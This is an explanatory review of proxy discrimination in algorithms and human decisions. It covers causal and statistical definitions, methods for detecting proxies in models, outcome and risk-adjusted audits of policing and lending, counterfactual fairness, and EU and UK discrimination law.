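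When a protected characteristic helps a model predict because it correlates with an unmeasured variable, measuring that variable may solve the problem. Insurers increasingly use devices that record sudden stops and other signs of careless driving, and with such data, inferring a driver's sex improves a model's predictions less. Prince and Schwarcz give another example, in which an employer needs tall workers but has no record of applicants' heights. A program might then use Netflix viewing habits as a stand-in for sex, because sex is a rough guide to height. If the data included height, the program would not need this proxy. Most other added data, however, makes a deleted characteristic easier to reconstruct.

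Prince and Schwarcz imagine a case in which a variable is correlated with race but predicts insurance claims for a separate reason. A Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers, and a life insurer's program learns to charge the group's members more. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk because members are more likely to have these cancers in their families. They say it is probably not a proxy for race in their sense, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model already had each person's genetic risk, but it would predict them as well as before if the model had each person's race instead.

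A small change to the hardship example has the same result. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of people with the hardship and 20% of people without it live in the North, where housing is cheap. Group A still has a larger share of northerners than Group B, 56% against 32%. But northerners now have a higher risk than southerners within each group, so adding group membership to the model reduces postcode's weight only slightly, from 17.5 points to 15.5.

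Real features seldom fit one pattern. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because they smoke and drink less, and perhaps partly because of social roles that nobody knows how to measure. A feature that stands in for sex in a life insurance model reflects all of these causes. Prince and Schwarcz accept that this makes it extremely difficult to tell in advance how much a given model will rely on proxies.

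They nevertheless call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when the law keeps a characteristic out of the data and no neutral data can replace its predictive power. This is plausible for an insurer with thousands of facts about each customer's behaviour. It is less certain for a risk score based on a short questionnaire, because a model can reconstruct the characteristic only from features that correlate with it, and a short questionnaire may contain few of them. In the hardship example, a model without postcode or any other feature would give everyone a score of 22%.

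### What would changing the proxy do?

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a model as free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of scores. They start with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. They call a variable a proxy if the protected characteristic influences it, directly or through other variables, and the people drawing the graph have chosen to treat it as one.

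Deleting the proxy may not be enough to pass this test. Suppose police patrol East more heavily, so living there adds two arrests to a person's record on average. If a risk model adds 5 points for each arrest, living in East raises the score by an average of 10 points, even with postcode deleted. To cancel this, the developer would have to put postcode back and subtract 10 points for living in East. In general, if each unit of the proxy P adds β to another feature X, and the model gives P and X the weights v and w, then changing P by one unit changes the score by v + wβ. This effect is zero when v = −wβ, but deleting P sets v to zero and leaves an effect of wβ.

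Kilbertus and colleagues also define a stricter test, unresolved discrimination. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018), a survey, explains that this test treats every path from the protected characteristic to the score as suspect, whereas the proxy test covers only paths that run through a proxy. The stricter test exempts paths through a "resolving" variable, whose influence people accept as legitimate, such as a qualification that the job really needs. A model with access to the protected characteristic can subtract the suspect influence. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a model without that access generally cannot cancel this influence without also losing some of the accepted influence.

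Both tests depend on having the right causal graph, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out. In the arrest example, somebody must know that living in East adds two arrests because of the patrols, not because people there commit more crimes.

### Capacity and use

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the field's many definitions and finds two elements in most of them. Proxy capacity is how accurately someone could reconstruct the protected characteristic from a feature or set of features. Proxy use is how far the model's output depends on those features. A model can have inputs with high proxy capacity without using them as proxies. For example, a photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a program analysing it may rely on something else. Weerts and colleagues treat the two elements as separate steps in a legal test for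 direct discrimination.

Capacity depends on where and how people use the model. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected characteristic is strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. Capacity also depends on the other features available. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a better guide to whether they are immigrants if the country is also known. The type of model matters too. If the characteristic depends on two numbers multiplied together, a model that can only add features will reconstruct it poorly. For this reason, Weerts and colleagues suggest measuring capacity by training a second model, of the same type as the one in use, to predict the protected characteristic from the features.

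Nearly every feature has some correlation with race, so a rule against every feature that correlates with race at all would forbid most models. It would also forbid features that nobody has reason to object to, such as Tschantz's example of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia. The test result correlates with race, but doctors use it because it detects the gene that causes the disease.

Measuring capacity also takes the categories for granted. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, describes the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who applied for American citizenship when only white people and people of African descent could be naturalised. In deciding whether he was white, the courts considered his caste, ancestry and birthplace. The article argues that such features helped to define race in the first place, so choosing which of them count as proxies is a political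 decision that no statistical method can make. Analysts can still measure a feature's association with the race column in a dataset, but that column records whatever the people who filled it in meant by race.

Whether a model uses a feature is easier to define, although the definitions can disagree. The simplest test is to change one feature, keep the others fixed and see whether the output changes. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to degree subject but a large weight to years of programming experience. Changing only the subject barely affects the score. But software engineering students start programming earlier, so a different subject would have led to different experience and a different score. The model therefore uses degree subject under the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues, though not under the simple test.

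### Finding proxies in a model

The omitted-variable formula suggests one way to look for proxies, which is to train the model with and without the protected characteristic and compare the weights. In the original hardship example, the weight on postcode falls from 7.2 points to zero when group membership is added, a sign that postcode was standing in for group. Researchers have used this method on the credit scores insurers use to set prices. According to Prince and Schwarcz, a study by Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum found that one insurer's use of such scores did not serve as a proxy for income.

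Tschantz points out that the comparison can mislead when two features are equally good predictors. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, gives two identical columns a weight of 0.5 each. If the auditor removes either column, the weight of the other rises to 1. Each then looks like a proxy for the other, and the auditor needs outside knowledge to decide which one is the proxy.

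In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for proxies inside the model. They treat the model as a program made of smaller calculations and examine each one. They flag a calculation if its result is both closely associated with the protected characteristic and influential on the final decision. To measure influence, they replace one person's result for that calculation with that of someone chosen at random and record how often the decision changes.

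A method that examines the calculations inside a decision system can uncover a proxy that is not visible in the final decisions. Suppose a bank approves loans for people in white neighbourhoods only if they are keen to borrow, and for people in Black neighbourhoods only if they are not keen and would probably turn the loan down. If half the applicants in each neighbourhood are keen, the approval rates are equal. But the calculation that sorts applicants by neighbourhood is closely associated with race and changes the decisions, so the method flags it.

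Datta and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset. They deleted sex and trained a decision tree to predict high income, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The first variable the tree used was the person's relationship to the householder, which was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the outcome. Deletion worked better on a Japanese dataset, though with only 125 credit applicants this is a limited test. The decisions of a tree trained without sex had an association with sex of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Joblessness, the first variable that tree used, had an association with sex of 0.020.

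The method needs access to the program itself. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs could satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. The method's results also depend on how the program is written, so a developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the same model in a form that the search would miss. Datta and colleagues do not claim to defend against this.

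### When many features combine

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that are weighted sums. In these models, a proxy may combine terms or parts of terms. Suppose that Z is +1 for people in Group A and −1 for people in Group B, and that N is random noise, also +1 or −1. The model's two features are Z + N and Z − N, each of which has a squared correlation of 0.5 with group membership. If the model adds the first feature to twice the second, taking all of the first term and half of the second gives 2Z. The noise cancels out, so this part of the model identifies everyone's group perfectly.

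The method searches all such mixtures for one that is both closely associated with the characteristic and influential. Influence is the variance of the mixture divided by the variance of the whole score, 4/10 in this example. An exact search can be too slow. A faster, approximate search may flag mixtures that are not proxies, but if it finds none, the model has no proxies above the chosen thresholds.

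Yeom and colleagues tested the method on two law enforcement datasets. In one of them, the strongest proxy became much weaker when they exempted a single input whose use might be justified. A court or regulator can then focus on whether that input is justified.

The search is harder for other kinds of model. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses many weak proxies that have a strong influence when combined. Each of the 101 facts in the earlier example has a squared correlation of 0.04 with group membership, so a detector that examines them separately and ignores anything below 0.1 would miss them all, even though together they identify the group 98% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch them, but it would also flag many harmless features.

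Testing combinations also produces false alarms. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and even if none were linked to the protected characteristic, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 61 of them. Small groups add more false alarms. In the Adult data, all 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues point out that 23 people are too few to support a general conclusion.

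Even when an auditor knows that a combination reveals a protected characteristic, it may be hard to find out whether the model uses that combination. An auditor can easily change one column in a table, or remove the word "women's" from a CV and see whether the score improves. It is much harder to change an applicant's writing style from typically female to typically male while keeping the rest of the CV the same. With photographs, researchers can map which pixels affect a prediction most, but if the map highlights the face, they cannot tell from it whether skin colour or something else about the face made the difference.

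Measuring association also requires data on the protected characteristic for at least a sample of people, and many organisations do not collect it. Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor may then have to infer people's race or sex from the other data to check whether the model does the same.

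## Can a disparity be blamed on discrimination when relevant facts were never recorded?

Unmeasured variables are a problem for people who audit decisions as well as for people who build models. An auditor who suspects discrimination usually starts with a table listing each person's group, some other facts about them, and what the judge, lender or police officer decided. She then compares people from different groups whose other facts match. She may find discrimination where there was none if she leaves out a legitimate reason for the decisions, and she may miss real discrimination if she includes a fact that is a proxy for group membership.

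### Too few controls or too many

Suppose a judge detains 60% of defendants who have missed an earlier court date and 10% of everyone else, regardless of group. If half of Group A and 30% of Group B have missed a date, the judge detains 35% of Group A and 25% of Group B. An auditor without data on missed dates will see a gap of 10 percentage points and may blame it on group membership. This error is omitted-variable bias, which also gave postcode its weight in the hardship example.

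One way to measure discrimination is to control for every recorded fact, which researchers call "kitchen sink" regression. They fit a model that predicts the decision from all the facts and from group membership, and treat the weight on group membership as the amount of discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, accept this as a test for disparate treatment but argue that it is a poor test for disparate impact. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. An auditor who controlled for diplomas at Duke Power would have compared Black graduates with white graduates, and Black non-graduates with white non-graduates. This would have hidden the effect of the diploma rule, the effect at issue in the case. Ayres calls this problem included-variable bias.

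*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* contains a model of the case. The company promotes only people with diplomas, and a graduate's chance of promotion rises with experience, from 0% for the newest employee to 100% for the longest-serving, with an average of 50%. At the 1960 diploma rates of 34% for white employees and 12% for Black employees, the company would promote 17% of its white employees and 6% of its Black employees, even though both groups have the same experience. If the auditor controls for the diploma as well as experience, this 11-point gap falls to zero.

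Controlling for neighbourhood also hides redlining. If a bank refuses every application from a mostly Black neighbourhood, it treats Black and white applicants there identically, so an auditor who compares neighbours finds nothing wrong. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) describes a police force that searches people on weaker evidence in minority neighbourhoods but applies one standard to everybody within each neighbourhood. Controlling for neighbourhood would hide the lower standard of evidence too.

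Leaving neighbourhood out can also be wrong, because an address can carry information that a lender may legitimately use. Dropping the column can then cause omitted-variable bias, while keeping it can cause included-variable bias. Ayres suggested keeping such columns but capping their weights at a level the decision-maker could justify. Jung and colleagues object that any particular cap is hard to work out and defend.

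### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no control variables. The auditor compares how often each group's borrowers repay their loans, rather than how often the bank lends to each group. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has apparently been lending only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants. Researchers have applied this outcome test to lending, hiring, academic publishing and, above all, policing, where they compare how often searches of each group find something illegal.

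The outcome test can wrongly indicate discrimination by a bank that holds all applicants to the same standard. Suppose that every white applicant has either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, every Black applicant has either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the bank can tell which is which. It lends to anyone whose chance is above 80%. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99% of the time. Under the outcome test, the higher rate among Black borrowers suggests that the bank demanded more of Black applicants, even though it applied the same cut-off to both groups.

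The mistake arises because Becker defines discrimination as a difference in cut-offs, while the test compares averages. The averages depend mostly on people far above the cut-off, whose loans were never in doubt. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Gaebler and Goel illustrate it with two groups whose chances of repayment are spread out smoothly. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other.

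The test can even identify the wrong group as the victim. Suppose the bank favours Black applicants by lending to all of them, including those with a 50% chance of repaying, while turning away white applicants with the same chance. If 95 out of 100 Black applicants are the reliable kind, Black borrowers will repay about 96.6% of the time. That is more than 95%, so the test still suggests discrimination against Black applicants.

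Comparing error rates between a majority and a minority group also suffers from inframarginality, as *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows. Error rates, like repayment rates, depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the cut-off. The unequal false positive rates that ProPublica found therefore do not by themselves show that COMPAS held Black defendants to a different standard.

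Gaebler and Goel address the problem by combining two simple tests. The combined test suggests discrimination only if the bank lends to a group less often and that group's borrowers also repay more often. If the two tests conflict, the result is inconclusive. They prove that a positive result is correct if, as the chance of repayment rises, the share of people with that chance who belong to a given group either always rises or always falls.

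The two kinds of borrower above break this condition. Everyone with a 95% chance of repaying is white and everyone with a 99% chance is Black, while the people with a 50% chance are mixed. Suppose 50 out of 100 white applicants and 40 out of 100 Black applicants are the reliable kind. The fair bank then lends to Black applicants less often, and those who get loans repay more often, so the combined test wrongly suggests discrimination. Gaebler and Goel accept that their test can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in another. They found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, when the combined test gave a definite answer, it nearly always identified the group that faced discrimination.

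They then applied it to 2.8 million stops made by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people when deciding whom to search, which conflicts with most other research. The combined test suggested discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The combined test needs only each group's search rate and success rate, so it is useful where records are poor, but it doesn't measure how large the discrimination is.

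### Comparing people at equal risk

With more detailed records, an auditor can estimate the size of an unjustified gap. Jung and colleagues did this for 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011, using a method they call risk-adjusted regression. After stopping someone, an officer may frisk them (pat down their outer clothing) if the officer believes they are carrying a weapon. A frisk therefore has a clear purpose, and it is clear whether it succeeded. Officers found a weapon in only 1.7% of frisks.

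Jung and colleagues first estimated each person's risk, the probability that the person had a weapon. They used everything officers had recorded before the frisk, including possible proxies for race. These records included the time and place, the suspected crime, the person's age and sex, and ticked boxes such as "furtive movements" or "suspicious bulge". The researchers trained the risk model on people officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to score everyone officers stopped in 2010 and 2011, including those they didn't frisk.

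In the next step they discarded all the other facts and predicted frisks from risk and race alone:

probability of a frisk = starting value for the person's group + slope × risk

The difference between two groups' starting values is the gap between members of those groups who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. A proxy can now explain a gap only to the extent that it predicts weapons. At Duke Power, a diploma that did not predict performance would have had no weight in the first step, so it could not have hidden a disparity in the second. The method limits each column's weight, as Ayres wanted, and uses the data to determine the limit.

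Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The size of the gap that remains after adjustment depends heavily on which factors the comparison holds constant.

| Held equal | Gap between Black or Hispanic and white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 points |
| Every recorded fact | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of having a weapon | about 15 points |

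The kitchen-sink figure is so low because it adjusts for every reason officers wrote down. One such reason, furtive movements, correlates with race but is a poor predictor of whether someone has a weapon. The risk-adjusted gap is even larger than the raw gap because the white pedestrians officers stopped were the most likely to be armed. Their average estimated risk in the supplement was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had based frisks on risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians most often.

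### How wrong could the risk estimates be?

Officers see things that no form records, such as how someone answers a question. If those cues indicated that Black pedestrians were riskier than the estimates suggest, part of the disparity would have a legitimate explanation. The last step of the method is to work out how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to overturn the result.

In a rough example with an invented slope, each extra percentage point of risk raises the frisk rate by 5 points. An unmeasured variable could then explain a 15-point gap in frisk rates only if the estimates understated Black pedestrians' risk, relative to white pedestrians', by 3 points. That would be a large error, since the average frisk has a 1.7% chance of finding a weapon.

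In their own calculation, Jung and colleagues allow every person's true risk to differ from the estimate. They fix the average size of the errors, then search for the sets of true risks that would make the gap as small and as large as possible. In each group, the average true risk among the people officers frisked must match the share who had weapons. Large gaps remained for both Black and Hispanic pedestrians even when the average error was half the base rate, or about 0.85 percentage points.

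To judge whether errors that large are plausible, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 of the form's tick boxes, which record the circumstances that prompted the stop, and re-estimated everyone's risk. The estimates moved by 0.7 points on average. This is a sensible benchmark, but an unrecorded cue could matter more than the recorded ones. The result is also weaker for particular parts of the city. When the researchers divided the precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the stops, the estimated gaps were similar. But in the set where almost nobody police stopped was white, an average error of 0.7 points could have reversed the gap or concealed one ten times as large.

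### What the police-stop audit takes for granted

The method assumes that risk, as the auditor defines it, covers nearly everything the decision-maker may legitimately consider. This assumption is reasonable for frisks, which the law allows only for the officer's safety. It would be harder to defend for sentencing, where a judge also weighs the seriousness of the crime.

The audit also needs a trustworthy label. An audit of weapon searches can use whether officers found a weapon, but an auditor of bail decisions would probably have to use rearrest. In the earlier example, 40% of people in both groups reoffend, but police arrest 30% of one group and 20% of the other. A judge who detained 30% of the first group and 20% of the second would appear to be following risk closely. The audit would find no unjustified gap, even though uneven policing would have distorted both the decisions and the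 label used to judge them.

Even a good label is missing for many people. For example, nobody knows whether the pedestrians whom officers did not frisk had weapons. In bail cases, nobody knows whether detained defendants would have got into trouble if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, address this by using courts that assign cases to judges nearly at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Because the most lenient judges release almost everybody, their cases give a good estimate of how often all the defendants in each group would get into trouble if released. This method works only where assignment is close to random, and it doesn't correct a biased label.

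The list of stops may itself be a product of discrimination. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, warn that this can lead researchers to underestimate discrimination after the stop. Suppose officers stop 100 white and 100 Black people who are behaving equally suspiciously, and frisk 60 of the white people and 80 of the Black people. They also stop another 100 Black people for no good reason and frisk 40 of them. The records will show a frisk rate of 60% for both races. Estimating risk helps if the records show that the extra 100 were unlikely to have weapons, but even then the audit does not count the unjustified stops as harm. Other researchers have replied that worries about bias in the list of stops may be misplaced, which Knox and colleagues dispute.

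Some police encounters are never recorded. Until July 2024, New York's police had to publish data only on stops that legally required reasonable suspicion of a crime or probable cause of a traffic violation. The vast majority of investigative encounters went unreported, according to *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* by the Thurgood Marshall Institute, a civil-rights research group.

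A gap at equal risk also does not show that anyone meant to discriminate, as a constitutional claim requires. The supplement places the method at the second stage of a disparate impact claim, where the defendant offers a justification. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court did find that the city's police had made stops with racial animus, and the evidence included a kitchen-sink regression.

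### Counterfactual fairness

The methods so far compare different people, but a model's prediction about someone can also be compared with the prediction it would have made had that person belonged to another group. The model is counterfactually fair if the two predictions are the same. The hypothetical change includes everything that group membership influences, not just the column that records it. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, explain the calculation with a model that predicts first-year law school grades from earlier grades and an admission test.

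The researcher draws a causal graph in which race influences both earlier grades and test scores, and grades influence test scores. She fits an equation to each arrow and works out what the equations leave unexplained about each student. Suppose the average grade is 65 in Group A and 70 in Group B. A student from Group A with a grade of 72 is 7 points above her group's average, so the equations imply that her grade would have been 77 in Group B. The 7 points are the same in either group, so a model that uses only these unexplained differences will be counterfactually fair, as long as the graph is right.

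An unmeasured common cause can make the graph wrong. Suppose group membership affects test scores only through grades, and each extra grade point adds 1 point to the test score. Private tutoring, which nobody recorded, raises both grades and test scores. The fitted equation therefore includes part of the tutoring effect in its estimate of the effect of grades, which comes out at 1.5 test points per grade point. Had our student belonged to Group B, her grade and test score would both have been 5 points higher. But the equation predicts a rise of 7.5 points in her test score, so her personal remainder for the test would fall by 2.5. A prediction based on that remainder still depends on her group, which the researcher built the model to prevent.

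Data on grades and scores generally cannot show how much of their connection comes from tutoring. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore vary the assumed strength of the hidden cause. They let the personal remainders for different variables be correlated, set a maximum correlation, and calculate the largest change in predictions that switching groups could produce. An expert can then judge whether a correlation strong enough to cause unacceptable unfairness is plausible. In their experiments, counterfactually fair models lost some fairness as the hidden correlation grew. Even when the correlation was high, they lost less fairness than ordinary models that used every feature or every feature except the protected characteristic. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) develops a similar sensitivity analysis for neural networks.

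*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines a further difficulty, which is how people are selected into a dataset. A dataset of law students contains only people whom a law school admitted, and a dataset of stops contains only people whom police noticed. If race affected who was included in the data, comparing the groups in it will not show what effect changing someone's race would have had.

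The same gap in the data can have different causes, and the cause can affect whether a disparity counts as wrongful discrimination. The philosophical paper *How I Would have been Differently Treated* discusses an imaginary risk tool called SUNDIAL, which has unequal false positive rates because its arrest data include no white students who know the law. In one version, the gap results from racist policing, since officers go into mostly Black schools and never into mostly white ones. In the other, it is an accident of sampling. The paper treats only the first as potentially wrongful discrimination, but an auditor with only the arrest data could not tell the two apart.

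### Can anyone change a person's race?

Some critics reject the hypothetical question itself. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose 2018 article Fawkes and colleagues cite, objects to treating race as something a researcher could change while keeping the rest of the person the same. A person's race affects where they grow up, how teachers and police treat them and what their name suggests to strangers. A researcher who changes all of that is describing somebody else's life, but changing only skin colour leaves out most of what race means.

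The objection is most damaging to counterfactual fairness, which depends on what one person would have been like if their race had been different. It is less of a problem for experiments that change what a decision-maker believes about someone's race, such as by putting a different name on the same application. Jung and colleagues avoid the question by only comparing groups of people with equal risk, and they accept in their supplement that defining the causal effect of race may be impossible. Their comparison can show that risk does not justify the gap, but it cannot show that race caused it.

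### Rerunning an algorithm

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove, because an auditor can repeat a program's decision exactly, or change one fact and run the program again. A judge cannot decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. People accused of discrimination may also lie about their reasons, and psychological research suggests that they often do not know what those reasons are.

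Kleinberg and colleagues separate the program that scores people, the "screener", from the program that produces it by learning from past cases, the "trainer". An auditor looking for the source of a disparity can then check in turn which outcome the developers chose to predict, which features and cases they gave the trainer, and how well the screener uses them. Any remaining disparity may come from disadvantages outside the decision, such as worse schools. An employer who relied on a manager's judgment would have no comparable record of what the manager was trying to achieve. Reading the code of a complex program is not enough to learn how it behaves, so the auditor has to run it, but she can experiment with it without understanding every line.

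Testing an algorithm for discrimination requires access to it. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. ProPublica's reporters had COMPAS scores and court records but not the program itself. They could compare outcomes between groups, but they could not change one answer on the questionnaire and recalculate the defendant's score.

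The argument is convincing for choices that developers make, such as the label and the features, but not for facts that nobody recorded. An auditor with the hardship model's program and training data could remove postcode, retrain the model and find that the difference between the groups' average scores disappeared. She would then know that postcode had produced the gap, but she would have to ask the defendants about their jobs to learn that postcode was standing in for unpredictable shifts at work.

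## When does the law treat the use of a proxy as discrimination?

An auditor who learns what postcode is a proxy for still has to ask whether the law forbids using postcode. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the answer depends largely on how closely the feature is linked to a protected characteristic. In the United States, it depends mainly on whether somebody intended to discriminate and, if not, whether any law still allows a complaint about effects alone.

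### Criteria inextricably linked to a characteristic

In 1990 the EU's highest court, now called the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), decided the case of Elisabeth Dekker. A Dutch training centre had refused to employ her because she was pregnant. The court found direct discrimination on grounds of sex, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It made no difference that no men had applied for the job. Weerts and colleagues call this inherent direct discrimination, where the decision-maker's criterion is so "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic that using it counts as using the characteristic.

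The available defences depend largely on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition system makes more errors for some populations than for others. Against a claim of indirect discrimination, the company can argue that no other system would keep passengers safe, but that argument generally fails if the discrimination is direct. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict insurance claims.

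Courts have had to decide which links are tight enough.

| Criterion | Characteristic | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| State retirement age, when it was 60 for women and 65 for men | Sex | Yes |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| A ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief at work | Religion or belief | Liable to be |
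| A ban on all visible signs of belief at work | Religion or belief | No |
| Country of birth | Ethnic origin | Not on that criterion alone |

The retirement case, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), concerned an English swimming pool that let in people of retirement age free. Retirement age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so between those ages women swam free and men paid. British judges have since required an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the protected characteristic: everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it, since men aged 65 or over also swam free in Eastleigh. The CJEU has been less strict. It found that a ban on conspicuous signs could be discriminatory because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban also affects people who wear a large political badge.

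Weerts and colleagues find that in each of these cases the claimant can say that the criterion would not have applied to them but for their protected characteristic, although no court has said so explicitly. A man of 62 would have reached retirement age if he had been a woman, and a Muslim woman would not wear a headscarf if she were not Muslim. They conclude that direct discrimination by proxy requires a deterministic link between the proxy and the protected characteristic, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination.

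A strong statistical association is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for direct discrimination. Suppose a company employs 500 men and 500 women, and 15 of the women are pregnant. Guessing each employee's sex from pregnancy alone will be right 51.5% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The 101 weak facts in the earlier example identify a person's group 98% of the time. Yet pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex, while the 101 facts would probably support only a claim of indirect discrimination, because some people outside the group share the same pattern. The same is true of postcode in the bail example, since some people in East do not belong to the minority.

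### The capacity-and-use test

An inextricable link satisfies only the capacity step of the test that Weerts and colleagues propose. To establish proxy use, the claimant must also show that the criterion led to less favourable treatment. The criterion need not be the only or main cause of that treatment, but it must have had a significant influence.

They illustrate the difference with an employee of a women-only gym who steals from a bag in the changing room. She would not have had access to the room but for her sex, but her employer dismisses her because of the theft, not because she is a woman. A British tribunal reasoned similarly about a woman whose manager dismissed her after their relationship ended. She argued that a man would have kept his job, but the tribunal held that the breakdown of the relationship was the only reason for her dismissal.

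In the Adult census data, the categories "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly satisfy the capacity step, because each is defined by sex. To prove use, a woman could ask the bank that refused her to change "wife" to "husband" in her file and rerun the model. If the decision changed, she would have good evidence of direct discrimination. Birth in Laos also matched a single racial category in those data, but it is a weaker candidate because the CJEU held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that nobody may presume a country has only one ethnic origin.

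More precise data can create links to protected traits that no developer intended. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is precise enough to tell a men's toilet from a women's toilet or to place someone inside a mosque. A program that learns which locations predict clicks could therefore treat people differently by sex or religion. It is unclear how complicated a combination of features the courts would accept as a single criterion.

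Weerts and colleagues offer their test as a way to find the clearest cases, and they warn developers not to treat passing it as proof that a model is lawful. European judges have decided these cases intuitively and not always consistently, and they do not rely only on the "but for" question. A person can also discriminate directly through conscious or unconscious prejudice, without using any inextricably linked criterion. Nobody has yet worked out how that part of the law would apply to a program.

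### Equality in context

Most proxies will therefore fall under indirect discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European courts have deliberately avoided saying how large a gap between groups is too large, although a threshold would help developers. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, and what evidence to admit. The result also depends on the country's history. Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality and conclude that no single fairness measure can capture it.

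They regard this flexibility as a strength of the law but think it works badly for software. People who suspect human discrimination often have some evidence, such as a remark or an obviously unequal rule, but someone whom a program has ranked lower may never learn that it ranked her. If the law sets no standard measure, developers can also pick whichever one makes their system look best.

As a remedy, they propose a standard form of evidence called conditional demographic disparity, which a judge would still have to interpret. The auditor compares a group's share of the bad decisions with its share of the good ones, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. The judge in an earlier example detained 60% of defendants who had missed a court date and 10% of the rest. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the comparison looks like this.

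| | Group A's share of those detained | Group A's share of those released |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 58% | 46% |
| Defendants who missed an earlier date | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Defendants who did not | 42% | 42% |

The disparity disappears once the auditor controls for missed court dates. That settles the case only if missed dates are a legitimate reason for detention, which a court has to decide. If she had controlled for neighbourhood instead, she might have concealed redlining. Wachter and colleagues accept that developers might choose conditions that favour them, and recommend publishing the figures so that others can challenge the choice.

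### Measures that preserve past inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* argues that many popular fairness measures fit poorly with the purpose of EU law. They distinguish formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, from substantive equality, which also requires removing disadvantages inherited from the past. They read EU law as aiming at substantive equality.

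A fairness measure is "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduced the labels in its data would always satisfy it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications applied to a company, and its managers hired 400 of the men and 200 of the women. A model that copied those decisions exactly would have a false positive rate of zero and a true positive rate of 100% for both sexes, so it would satisfy equalised odds. It would still hire men at twice the rate of women. Demographic parity, which compares the rates of positive decisions, would reveal the gap.

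Wachter and colleagues class 13 of the 20 fairness measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving, including calibration and equalised odds. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which kind of error mattered, but both judged COMPAS against recorded rearrests. A perfect predictor of rearrest would have satisfied them both, even if the records reflected uneven policing.

England's school grades in 2020 illustrate the problem. The pandemic had prevented exams from taking place, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted grades to match each school's past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved, and these pupils were disproportionately poor or from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades in line with teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues point out that this corrected the algorithm's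 error but did not address why some schools had done badly.

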